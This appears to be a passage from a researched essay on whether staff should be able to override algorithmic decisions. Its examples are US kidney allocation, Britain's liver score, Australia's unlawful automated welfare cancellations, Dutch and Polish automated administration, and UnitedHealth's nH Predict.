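Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that broken legs exist but argued that people see too many of them. When clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they wrote, their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. An invented example shows how this can happen even to perceptive staff. Among 1,000 cases, 20 are real broken legs, and the formula gets all of them wrong. It is right in 90% of the others. Staff spot all 20 broken legs but also mistake 40 ordinary cases for broken legs. Overriding the formula in all 60 cases corrects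 24 errors, 20 in the real broken legs and 4 in the ordinary cases, but creates 36 new ones. As a result, 12 more people get the wrong decision than if staff had always followed the formula. With 25 false alarms instead of 40, staff would on average have corrected as many errors as they created.

In the same calculation, a complete ban on overrides gives the 20 people with real broken legs the wrong decision every time, whereas staff who raised only ten false alarms would do better than the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode more sparingly, though they thought nobody had yet studied this properly. Their argument therefore depends on how staff behave in practice, which experiments on overrides can measure.

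### How the United States matches kidneys to patients

About 90,000 Americans wait for a kidney from a deceased donor each year. The country's 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations recover the organs and offer them to transplant hospitals. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules on which patients come first. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

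When a kidney becomes available, software produces a ranked list of patients called a match run. According to Ashlagi and Roth's *Out of Sequence Offers* (2026), the list includes every compatible patient on the active waiting list, except those whose hospitals have set filters that exclude organs of that kind. A patient's rank depends mainly on waiting time, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). Extra priority goes to children, people living nearby and people whose immune systems would reject most donors' organs. Staff at the procurement organisation then contact hospitals in list order, and the kidney goes to the first patient whose hospital accepts it.

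A surgeon may refuse a kidney offered to a patient, but the hospital must give the OPTN its reasons, as HRSA noted in May 2025. The surgeon may not give the kidney to another of her patients she thinks more deserving. This resembles an approval requirement, because a patient gets a kidney only if the list reaches that patient and the surgeon agrees. Federal rules make a narrow exception to avoid wasting organs. If a hospital has already received an organ and the intended patient turns out to be unable to use it, the hospital may transplant it into another suitable patient.

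Staff who have the right to refuse a system's decision can use it to make the decision themselves. For example, a hospital that wants a kidney for its sixth-ranked patient can refuse it for the five ranked above. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* (2026) tests the benign explanation that doctors skip patients who would benefit from waiting for a better kidney and choose one who needs a transplant now.

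### How staff came to skip the list

A kidney deteriorates while it is on ice, and every refusal takes time. After a string of refusals, staff at a procurement organisation may fear that the kidney will be discarded. "They're just trying to find a home for it," the researcher Jesse Schold told CU Anschutz, his university's news service. So they enter a code to skip the patients next in line and ring a hospital known for accepting difficult organs. They often make an "open offer", which lets the hospital choose any of its patients. The hospitals they skipped may never learn that the kidney was available.

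Out-of-sequence transplants used to be rare. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026) reports that they made up about one in 45 transplanted organs in 2018 and nearly one in five in 2024. Wilkerson reports a similar rise, from about 1% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. For kidneys alone, Yu and colleagues counted 4,595 out-of-sequence transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants.

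Staff also gave up on the list much sooner. On the list for a typical out-of-sequence kidney, the first patient skipped was number 466 in 2020 and number 29 in 2024. A kidney is plainly hard to place after hospitals have turned it down for 465 patients, but this is much less obvious after 28 refusals.

Two policy changes probably encouraged this. In 2020 Medicare, the federal health insurer, adopted new performance measures that put procurement organisations under pressure to get more of the organs they recovered transplanted. In 2021 the OPTN began offering kidneys across wider areas, which led to many more offers and longer journeys. Procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, and hospitals are more likely to refuse these kidneys.

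### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues separated the choices of staff from the quality of the organs by studying 4,313 donors who had each given two kidneys, one to a patient in the proper order and the other to someone out of sequence. Since both kidneys came from the same donor, they should have been similar in quality.

| Recipients, 2020–2024 | Kidney offered in order | Kidney offered out of sequence |
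|---|---|---|
| Typical place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Typical time on dialysis, for those who had started it | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Male | 56.9% | 66.1% |

Some of these differences follow from the ranking itself. Priority depends mainly on waiting time, so people further down the list have usually spent less time on dialysis. But the list gives no priority for being male or having private insurance, and those gaps are what one would expect if the argument from equal treatment is right. They do not show that anyone intended to favour these groups. A hospital that can choose freely may pick whoever is healthiest or can arrive soonest, and such patients may tend to be better off.

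Hospitals gained unequally too. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that a limited number of hospitals performed a third of these transplants between 2020 and 2023. A 2025 *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), found that some hospitals had quietly drawn up "hot lists" of preferred patients. The people they passed over rarely knew where they stood or whether they had been skipped.

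In November 2024, members of the OPTN's standards committee discussed a procurement organisation whose chief executive had business ties with a local hospital. According to HRSA's directive of February 2025, they thought the number of organs going to that hospital out of sequence raised concern about possible "organ diversion". This was not a finding of corruption, but because staff could skip the list whenever they judged a kidney to be at risk, the committee could not easily tell whether they had done so to favour the hospital or to save the organs.

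### Whether skipping saved kidneys

If skipping the list saved organs that would otherwise have been wasted, the patients who were passed over lost little, because they or their surgeons would have refused those organs anyway. DPC (2025), an organisation led by dialysis and transplant patients, asked HRSA to find out whether this was true.

Most of the evidence suggests that skipping patients on the waiting list usually didn't save kidneys from going unused. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that the share of kidneys that hospitals used did not change appreciably as the practice spread. Of the kidneys that went out of sequence, 41% were in the better half for quality. HRSA's July 2025 memo cites research that found no link between how much a procurement organisation increased its skipping and how many of its kidneys went unused. The number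 of kidneys that doctors recovered but never transplanted rose by 83% in five years, to 9,266 in 2024, according to *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025) by AOPO, the procurement organisations' own association.

Comparing the paired kidneys supports the same conclusion. The out-of-sequence kidney spent 24 hours on ice, about five more than its partner, and travelled further. Staff trying to find a willing hospital quickly might have started with the one that had just accepted the other kidney, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. Patients and their transplanted kidneys survived about equally well in both groups, so letting hospitals choose the recipient produced no measurable medical gain.

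However, donors were getting older and sicker, so waste might have risen even faster if staff had kept to the list. Yu and colleagues examined only kidneys that reached a patient, so their study can't show how many would have gone unused. Their data also didn't record whether one kidney of a pair was damaged. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant, made up 58% of the out-of-sequence group, which suggests that staff were sometimes responding to real differences between a donor's two kidneys. A hospital that has accepted one doubtful kidney may also not want to take the same risk twice.

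Skipping probably saved some kidneys, but far fewer than it diverted from the people at the top of the list. *Fixing a Mismatch* defends the practice when staff use it properly, but argues that it would be better to change the ranking so that older kidneys go quickly to older patients nearby. Most surgeons already want to do this, and the change would let them do it while following the list.

Ashlagi and Roth make a more general proposal, that the software draw up a new list after each refusal, using what the refusal reveals. They cite a study by Guan and colleagues, which found that a kidney normally has a 28% chance of going unused. If five hospitals each decline it for several patients at once before surgeons have removed it, the chance rises to 88%. A rule could respond to such a run of refusals without leaving anyone to decide whom to skip. Supporters of binding give the same answer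 to the broken leg, and it works here because runs of refusals are common enough to study.

### The return to the list

HRSA's directive of February 2025 told the OPTN to make its members follow the rules again. It said that the exception for waste applied to hospitals and did not allow procurement organisations to skip patients. Those organisations had to offer organs to individual patients rather than to hospitals, which ruled out open offers. HRSA also objected to offers made by personal phone and text message, which nobody could audit, and to the growing use of a vague code, "other, specify", to explain why patients had been passed over.

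The directive mostly restated the existing rules. Staff had been able to depart from the match run because the software accepted their codes and nobody did much about it. The OPTN's standards committee had reviewed allocations every month, but HRSA later concluded, in its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*, that the reviews had not led to meaningful action against offenders. HRSA replaced them with compliance reports on each procurement organisation and a public dashboard, which the government launched in August 2025.

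Skipping became less common after HRSA began watching. It fell from 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024 to 15.2% of allocations in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. At the OPTN board's November 2025 meeting, members heard that skipping was still declining nationally but wondered whether the decline would last once scrutiny eased. Skipping was also far from eliminated, with a median rate of 15.5% across procurement organisations in the year to November 2025, according to HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*.

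Surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, up from 48,150 the year before, even though fewer people donated organs after death, according to The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal*. These totals cover all organs, so they are only weak evidence about kidneys, but they don't support the fear that obeying the list would cause many deaths.

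Some discretion had meanwhile shifted to the people entering the data. In a December 2025 letter, HRSA described hospitals that accepted an organ for one patient and then gave it to a "backup" patient of their choice. The procurement organisation would change the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the record showed a refusal that had never happened. Another HRSA letter that month reported more than 700 active registrations at 16 hospitals that were set to accept organs only from donors aged 98 or 99. These patients were listed as waiting for a transplant, but almost no organ could match them. Some hospitals traced the practice to advice from 2020 on pausing offers during the Covid pandemic. Whatever the motive, a strict ranking guarantees equal treatment only if the people who enter the data are honest and careful.

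The OPTN has also been trying to add a legitimate fast route to its rules. In September 2025 its board considered extending a trial scheme for such routes to the end of 2026. Each trial must state in advance which organs and patients qualify, and its terms must be public. By January 2026 the OPTN was discussing a version for kidneys in which several hospitals could consider an offer at the same time, but the highest-ranked patient among those accepting would still get the organ. In April 2026 the board heard that its working group had drafted criteria for which kidneys need this route. Parts of the wider plan were still waiting for new software.

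Procurement organisations still face pressure to depart from the list. On 3 November 2026 Medicare confirmed that it would keep ranking them by performance, and it expects to open 35 of their areas to competitors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). Staff who follow the list and lose a kidney may therefore hurt their employer's chances of staying in business.

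Changes to a ranking also matter more when staff must follow it. Lung patients in the United States get a composite score, 10% of which used to reflect how easily the lungs could reach them. In November 2025 the OPTN board wanted to raise that share to 15% as an emergency measure, partly to reduce skipping. Every member of its expert lung committee was uneasy, because skipping was already falling and the committee had had little time to model the effects. The committee's modelling suggested that a share above 15% would lead to more deaths on the waiting list, and that short patients might be disadvantaged even at 15%. The committee agreed to 15% only as the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. The board approved the change by 30 votes to 2. In February 2026 several patient groups, led by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), formally asked for an explanation.

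### The British liver score

Britain deliberately took the choice of liver recipient away from surgeons. Until March 2018, a liver from a donor who had died while on a ventilator usually went first to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors chose who would receive it. Since then NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has offered most of these livers to a named patient anywhere in the country. People in immediate danger and a few other groups come first, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A formula called the Transplant Benefit Score ranks the rest.

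Most countries give livers to the sickest patients first, but the British score estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver on offer than without it. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* A very ill patient who is unlikely to survive the operation scores low, and so does a patient who can safely wait. Before adopting the score, officials used a simulation to compare it with ranking by need alone, ranking by likely success and the existing system. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in the simulation, the score reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

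The score had a bias of its own. Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024 that it gave younger adults less priority than older people with liver disease of similar severity. The main reason is that it counts survival only over the next five years. In an invented example, a woman of 30 can expect to live for 4.6 of those years with a transplant and 3.4 without one, a gain of 1.2 years. A man of 60 can expect 4.2 years with a transplant and 2.4 without, a gain of 1.8. The liver goes to him, although she might gain 25 years over a lifetime and he might gain ten, because the score leaves out any benefit after the first five years.

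A surgeon who notices this can refuse a liver offered to the man, but she cannot redirect it to the woman. Only NHS Blood and Transplant can change the score, with advice from a group of liver specialists, and any change applies to every patient on the list. Supporters of binding staff to the system would see that as a strength. Researchers could find the bias because the formula was written down and applied in the same way to thousands of people. If seven centres had each favoured older patients for their own unwritten reasons, the pattern would have been much harder to detect, and nobody could have corrected it by changing one number. Until the score is changed, young patients remain at a disadvantage that their own doctors may recognise but cannot correct.

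## The case for giving staff the last word

People who would give staff the last word argue that binding rules waste what staff know, as with the liver doctors and their young patients. They also argue that each applicant deserves a judgement on her own case, and that a faulty rule will keep producing the same mistake until someone is allowed to depart from it. Finally, they say nobody can properly be held responsible for a decision they had no power to change. Courts in England and other Commonwealth countries have turned part of this view into law. Two Australian agencies broke that law for more than two years because nobody updated their software.

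### What staff can see

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of frontline discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees, such as teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what happens to them. A law may promise support to people unable to work, but a caseworker decides whether a particular man's bad back qualifies him. Lipsky argued that their many small decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually experience.

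He thought organisations could not simply remove discretion from these jobs, because the situations vary too much for instructions to cover and often require one person to observe and respond to another. For instance, an assessor might notice that an applicant who says she cooks for herself has nothing in the fridge.

Conversation also brings out facts that are missing from the file. Services Australia, which pays Australian benefits, assesses unemployed people who have repeatedly failed to do what their benefits require. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia carried out 3,820 of these assessments between July and September 2024 and found 51% of the people incapable of meeting the requirements that outsourced job agencies had set for them. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was newly disclosed information.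 Nearly 1,200 people therefore had their penalty points reset to zero largely because of what they told an officer, though some may have told their job agency this earlier without the agency recording it.

In October 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that banks would use a new automated check to flag claimants who might have undeclared savings or might have stayed abroad too long. The department says a flag doesn't indicate wrongdoing, only that a case may need further enquiries. Those enquiries could reveal facts that a bank balance doesn't show, such as that a claimant is holding money for a sick relative.

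Lipsky believed that machines could not replace this kind of judgement. His claim is harder to defend now that language models can read an assessor's notes. But a model still receives only what someone chose to write down, and Australia's home care algorithm does not use notes.

### Being heard, and having someone answer

Even if assessors were no more accurate than the software, applicants should be able to raise any relevant fact, including one nobody foresaw, with someone who can act on it. A fixed questionnaire limits in advance which facts can count, which is how the broken-leg problem arises. Some people would prefer an assessor because she judges each applicant as an individual rather than as one of a group of similar people. This argument is weaker, because an assessor who concludes that a woman can't manage alone is also generalising from people she has met before.

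The argument about repeated mistakes is more practical. Suppose a form gives too little weight to a disease that affects 300 applicants a year, and its designers revise it every two years. By the next revision, 600 people will have received too little help. If assessors can override the form and they notice half of these cases, 300 people get the right amount immediately. The designers also receive 300 written reasons that mention the same disease. Supporters of binding staff to the form reply that a flaw in a written rule is easy to find and correct, but this can take a long time. The British liver score had been in use for six years when Attia and colleagues published their findings on its bias against younger adults.

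Answering for a decision means giving the reasons that determined it and accepting that one could have decided otherwise. An officer who must adopt a system's result can report it but can't honestly defend it as her own decision. Designers and ministers can answer for the rule if they know what it does, but they are less able to explain why it was right to apply it to someone whose circumstances they never considered.

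### The rule against fettering discretion

When a statute gives a public body a choice, the body must not "fetter its discretion", which means binding itself so tightly that it no longer makes the choice. The leading statement of this rule is in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

A 1966 Act provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, normally at 20% of the cost. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders in three years, so the grants would have been worth more than £800,000. But each cylinder cost about £20, and the Board had a rule against paying grants on items costing less than £25. The company argued that the Board could not lawfully refuse on that ground alone.

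The company lost this argument. Lord Reid, joined by three of the other four judges, accepted that an authority handling many similar applications will develop a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule. He saw nothing wrong with that if the authority remained "willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It didn't have to hold a hearing in person. It was enough that the officials had carefully considered everything the company put to them.

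Reid was building on a 1919 case in which a landowner, Kynoch, wanted to construct a deep-water wharf on the Thames. The Port of London Authority refused permission because Parliament had given it the duty of providing such facilities. The court upheld the refusal because the authority had considered the merits of the application. Lord Justice Bankes contrasted this with a body that resolves never to hear applications of a particular kind, whoever makes them.

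Under this rule, a public body may decide nearly all its cases by score, but if the statute gives it a choice, it may not treat the score as final regardless of what an applicant says. This gives frontline staff less than Lipsky's readers might hope for. The person who listens need not be the one who met the applicant, so an agency might comply by having assessors refer doubtful results to head office. Nor does anyone have to grant an exception. The fifth judge, Viscount Dilhorne, doubted that officials should have to consider applications that their policy was bound to defeat, which he called "somewhat pointless", though he accepted that applicants could ask for a change of policy.

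The rule covers statutory powers, so it offers little help to someone rejected by a private lender's software. It also does not apply when the legislature removes the choice. If the 1966 Act had ordered the Board to refuse grants for items under £25, the Board would have had no discretion to fetter. Australian home care delegates are in roughly that position.

### A discretion missing from the software

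Since 2018 Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise unemployed people who don't apply for enough jobs, miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements of their benefits. Job agencies set most of the requirements and record a demerit when someone fails to meet one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements, and anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone". There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the payment and must wait four weeks before applying again.

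The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how that last penalty worked. An officer at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the software automatically cancelled the payment. Until April 2022 the law said the payment "must" stop at that point, so the software took no choice away from the officer.

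Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The officer now also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. That person might have no good excuse, but losing four weeks' income would be harsh.

Nobody changed the software, so it went on cancelling payments as soon as officers recorded a failure, and the officers did not consider the new question. An officer who thought cancellation too harsh would presumably have had to record an excuse she didn't believe. The officers had the authority to override the software but no button for doing so. The home care tool later had the opposite defect, an override button that staff had no legal authority to use.

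Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the two agencies responsible unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. The basic payment was at least about A$715 a fortnight when the Ombudsman reported, so someone who went four weeks without it lost at least A$1,430. The Ombudsman noted that people living on this payment were already below the poverty line.

The mistake began in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework. DEWR had instructed the lawyers drafting the amendment, and believed the new wording only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew about the automatic cancellations, while its lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". But within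 days, DEWR recorded that the two agencies had identified no effects on Services Australia's work.

Their quality checks did not catch the problem either. Staff mostly checked whether individual decisions followed the usual process, and both agencies assumed that the process was lawful. Outside lawyers spotted the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received their draft advice in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations in July. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had apparently chosen to let job seekers bear the risk during the delay.

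The case supports the argument about repeated mistakes, but it also shows that a legal right to decide is not enough. Parliament gave officers formal authority in April 2022, but they had no real authority for the next 27 months because their software, guidance and training were all based on the old law.

It also shows that someone can be formally responsible for a decision whose merits no one has considered. Australian law treats a computer's decision under this scheme as the DEWR secretary's own, so someone was formally answerable throughout. Officers telephoned people to explain the outcome, and a letter followed that gave the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason. No one could explain why cancellation was the right response, because no one had considered whether it was. Political responsibility has also been hard to establish. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), which campaigns for welfare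 recipients, complains in its statement *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, called the system's legality "a matter for the secretary".

### How many payments a person might have saved

DEWR later reviewed all the cancellations and decided to compensate only the people who would have kept their payments if officers had applied the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, averaging about A$1,440 each. By the department's own assessment, lawful use of the discretion would have changed the result in about two-thirds of the cases. That proportion is striking because an officer had already considered and rejected the person's excuse in every case.

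The figure is still only a rough guide to what officers would have done at the time. The reviewers knew that the agencies had broken the law and that the public was watching, which may have made them generous. An officer in 2022 who regarded cancellation as routine might have cancelled many of the same payments. On the other hand, the remaining 313 cancellations were not necessarily sensible. The reviewers relied on old records, and the Ombudsman found that the information that job agencies gave Services Australia was often minimal and generic. He also thought it unfair to expect people to produce evidence about events three years earlier when the government had made the mistake.

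### Since the pause

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), but repairing the system has taken longer. In a review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. Garbutt-Young, in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, reported that the system would be offline for several months for a major upgrade.

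The cancellations at the centre of the case have not resumed. In August 2026, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, and the use of discretion "where required by law". The promise of discretion therefore depends on what the law requires, and a future parliament could restore the word "must" and make the automatic cancellations lawful again.

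Another type of cancellation resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. It applies to people whose payments are already suspended and who don't take a required step to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. This type affects far more people. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before pausing them, and that the cancellations can again happen without human oversight. Duggan had made their return conditional on software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and successful testing. The Point (2026) reported in *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* that welfare groups wanted the government to abandon the restart and warned that people could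 be left without money for food or rent.

Compensation now extends well beyond the original 964. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) puts the number invited to apply at more than 50,000. DEWR says it is sending invitations in batches to those most likely to qualify, though anyone affected can apply. The department has yet to finalise the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated processes. Parliament required the framework in the same 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may", and a draft went out for public consultation in September 2026.

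### Discretion and bias

Those who want staff bound by the system's decisions reply that discretion allows prejudice and luck to affect outcomes, along with useful facts. When American staff bypassed the kidney list, for example, the organs went more often to men and to people with private insurance. This fits Lipsky's book, much of which describes how overworked staff cope by rationing their time, sorting people into crude types and favouring those who seem likely to succeed.

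The Australian system gives this reply some support. In the assessments the Ombudsman examined, outcomes depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to describe their troubles to a stranger. The interviews that helped nearly 1,200 people in three months may therefore have failed others with equally good reasons, such as people who spoke little English or didn't know which facts mattered.

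First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but on average only 16% of the people using the job agencies over most of the same period. That means they lost payments about four and a half times as often as everyone else. The software automatically cancelled the payment of anyone with a recorded third failure, so the gap must have arisen before that step. Job agencies may have set unsuitable requirements, and agencies or officers may have been less willing to accept some people's excuses. Some people, such as those in remote areas, may also have found the requirements harder to meet.

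Making the last step automatic did not remove this inequality, because the software acted on what people had already recorded. Officers who were free to spare someone might have narrowed the gap or widened it, but none of them used that freedom, so we can't tell from this case which would have happened. The case does undermine the assumption that binding results treat people equally. A system can treat two people identically on paper even though an agency carefully recorded one person's illness and ignored the other's.

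Defenders of discretion can also try to make it fairer. The Ombudsman recommended that job agencies keep fuller records and pass them on, so that decisions depend less on how well someone performs in an interview. This would help people who struggle to explain themselves, but not people whom an officer is inclined to disbelieve. To catch that kind of bias, an agency could require written reasons and compare how often officers spare people from different groups. This works only if officers record their exceptions openly. If they have to enter an excuse they don't believe in order to spare someone, the figures won't show that they made an exception, or any prejudice in how they chose whom to spare.

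## The case that authority lies with designers and managers either way

People who take the third view doubt that much depends on whether staff may override a system's result, because designers and managers set the questions, thresholds and workloads either way, and decide what happens to an assessor who disagrees with the software too often. Supporters and critics of overrides both assume that whether staff may do so matters a great deal.

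The Australian benefits officers are an extreme example, because they had a legal discretion for 27 months but no way to use it. A harder test of the view is a case where staff can overrule the system in practice, as Polish job centre clerks could.

### From officials to designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, gave this view much of its vocabulary. They studied student grants and traffic fines, two areas in which the Dutch government makes decisions in bulk. Officials of the kind Lipsky described had once judged these cases themselves, but both areas were becoming what Bovens and Zouridis call system-level bureaucracies, in which software decides the cases and its designers hold the discretion.

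The officials who once awarded student grants had wide discretion and sometimes used it badly. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Officials could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. To print decisions from templates, the agency needed fixed categories of decision, which required a standard method of assessment and then a standard set of questions. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law replaced them with clerks who typed in students' forms and had no part in the decision.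 Bovens and Zouridis call this middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too.

Officials kept the formal right to decide for some years after it had stopped making much difference. Politicians approved the new laws and paid for the computers but, according to Bovens and Zouridis, never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

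Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. Then cameras and a central computer took over most cases, with a fixed fine for each offence. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might have paid less under the old system, but the new law did not allow a reduction.

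Discretion moved to the people who turned the law into code, because statutes contain vague terms and a program needs exact ones. The designers of the student grant software, for instance, had to decide what the rules on travel expenses meant, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads a rule can harm every applicant, not just the people whose cases a single official handles. Adensamer and colleagues similarly distinguish the "retail bias" of individual decision makers from the "wholesale bias" of a shared system.

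Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to review how new rules would be translated into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens could check them. They limited their argument to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would develop the same way. Home care assessment shares features with both kinds of work, since it combines a long conversation with a formula.

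Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on Dutch legal expert systems, which found that most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. They suggest that the screen-level stage, in which a person has the final say over the computer's proposal, may be constitutionally the worst of the three arrangements.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

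Governments have made human oversight their main safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green makes two criticisms of these policies. The first, which experiments can test, is that people are usually poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The second is that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt systems that nobody should be using.

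In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but allowed its use because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that changes no sentences is pointless, and that if it does change some, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to use. Relying on the judge's discretion let the court avoid that question.

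Human oversight also gives an organisation someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators too. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective who arrests someone on such weak evidence has surely done wrong, and Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. But disciplining two officers did not address the decision to buy and use the software.

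This second criticism would still have some force even if staff were excellent at catching errors. Some critics object to predictive policing, for example, because they think it expands surveillance unjustly. Better oversight would make the predictions more accurate and the programme harder to oppose.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. First, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, showing that the algorithm is reliable enough for what is at stake and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If staff are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also test whether they make better decisions with it, starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people and then on practitioners. Second, the agency must publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. Green's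 model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Under these rules, software would decide most or all cases where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Green warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse.

Australia's home care tool would probably have failed at the first stage, because nobody had trialled the final version. The second stage is less reliable, because elected bodies can only approve what an agency shows them, and an agency that wants a system will itself write the case for it. A Senate committee scrutinised the home care rules, for example, but the rules left out the equations that help set people's funding.

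### Polish clerks and the three profiles

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person 24 set questions, and software used the answers to score how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. The profile determined what help the job centre could offer. People in the third profile, who supposedly had the poorest prospects, could get very little of the training and other support available to those in the second.

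Clerks were allowed to change a profile they thought was wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. According to the foundation, the main reasons were that clerks had too little time to consider the result, feared trouble with their superiors if they changed it, and believed the computer was objective.

A low override rate would be reassuring if clerks had examined each profile and agreed with it. The first two reasons suggest that many hadn't, or that they disagreed and kept quiet. However, the rate leaves out any influence that clerks, like Australia's home care assessors, had through the answers they recorded.

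Even if managers had given clerks more time and made it safe to disagree, clerks could only have moved people between three profiles that the government had designed. Poland's human rights commissioner successfully challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out in a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, what data job centres could collect for profiling. The tribunal objected to who had written the rules. Poland abolished the profiles the following year, which affected every job seeker, including the 99.4% whose profiles no clerk had changed.

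### UnitedHealth's predicted lengths of stay

Polish clerks deferred to the software without a formal order. In an ongoing American lawsuit, families allege that a company punished staff who did not follow a prediction.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. When a member leaves hospital to recover in a nursing facility, the insurer decides how long it will pay. Its subsidiary naviHealth, renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, manages these stays, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The subsidiary's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others. It estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home.

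The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

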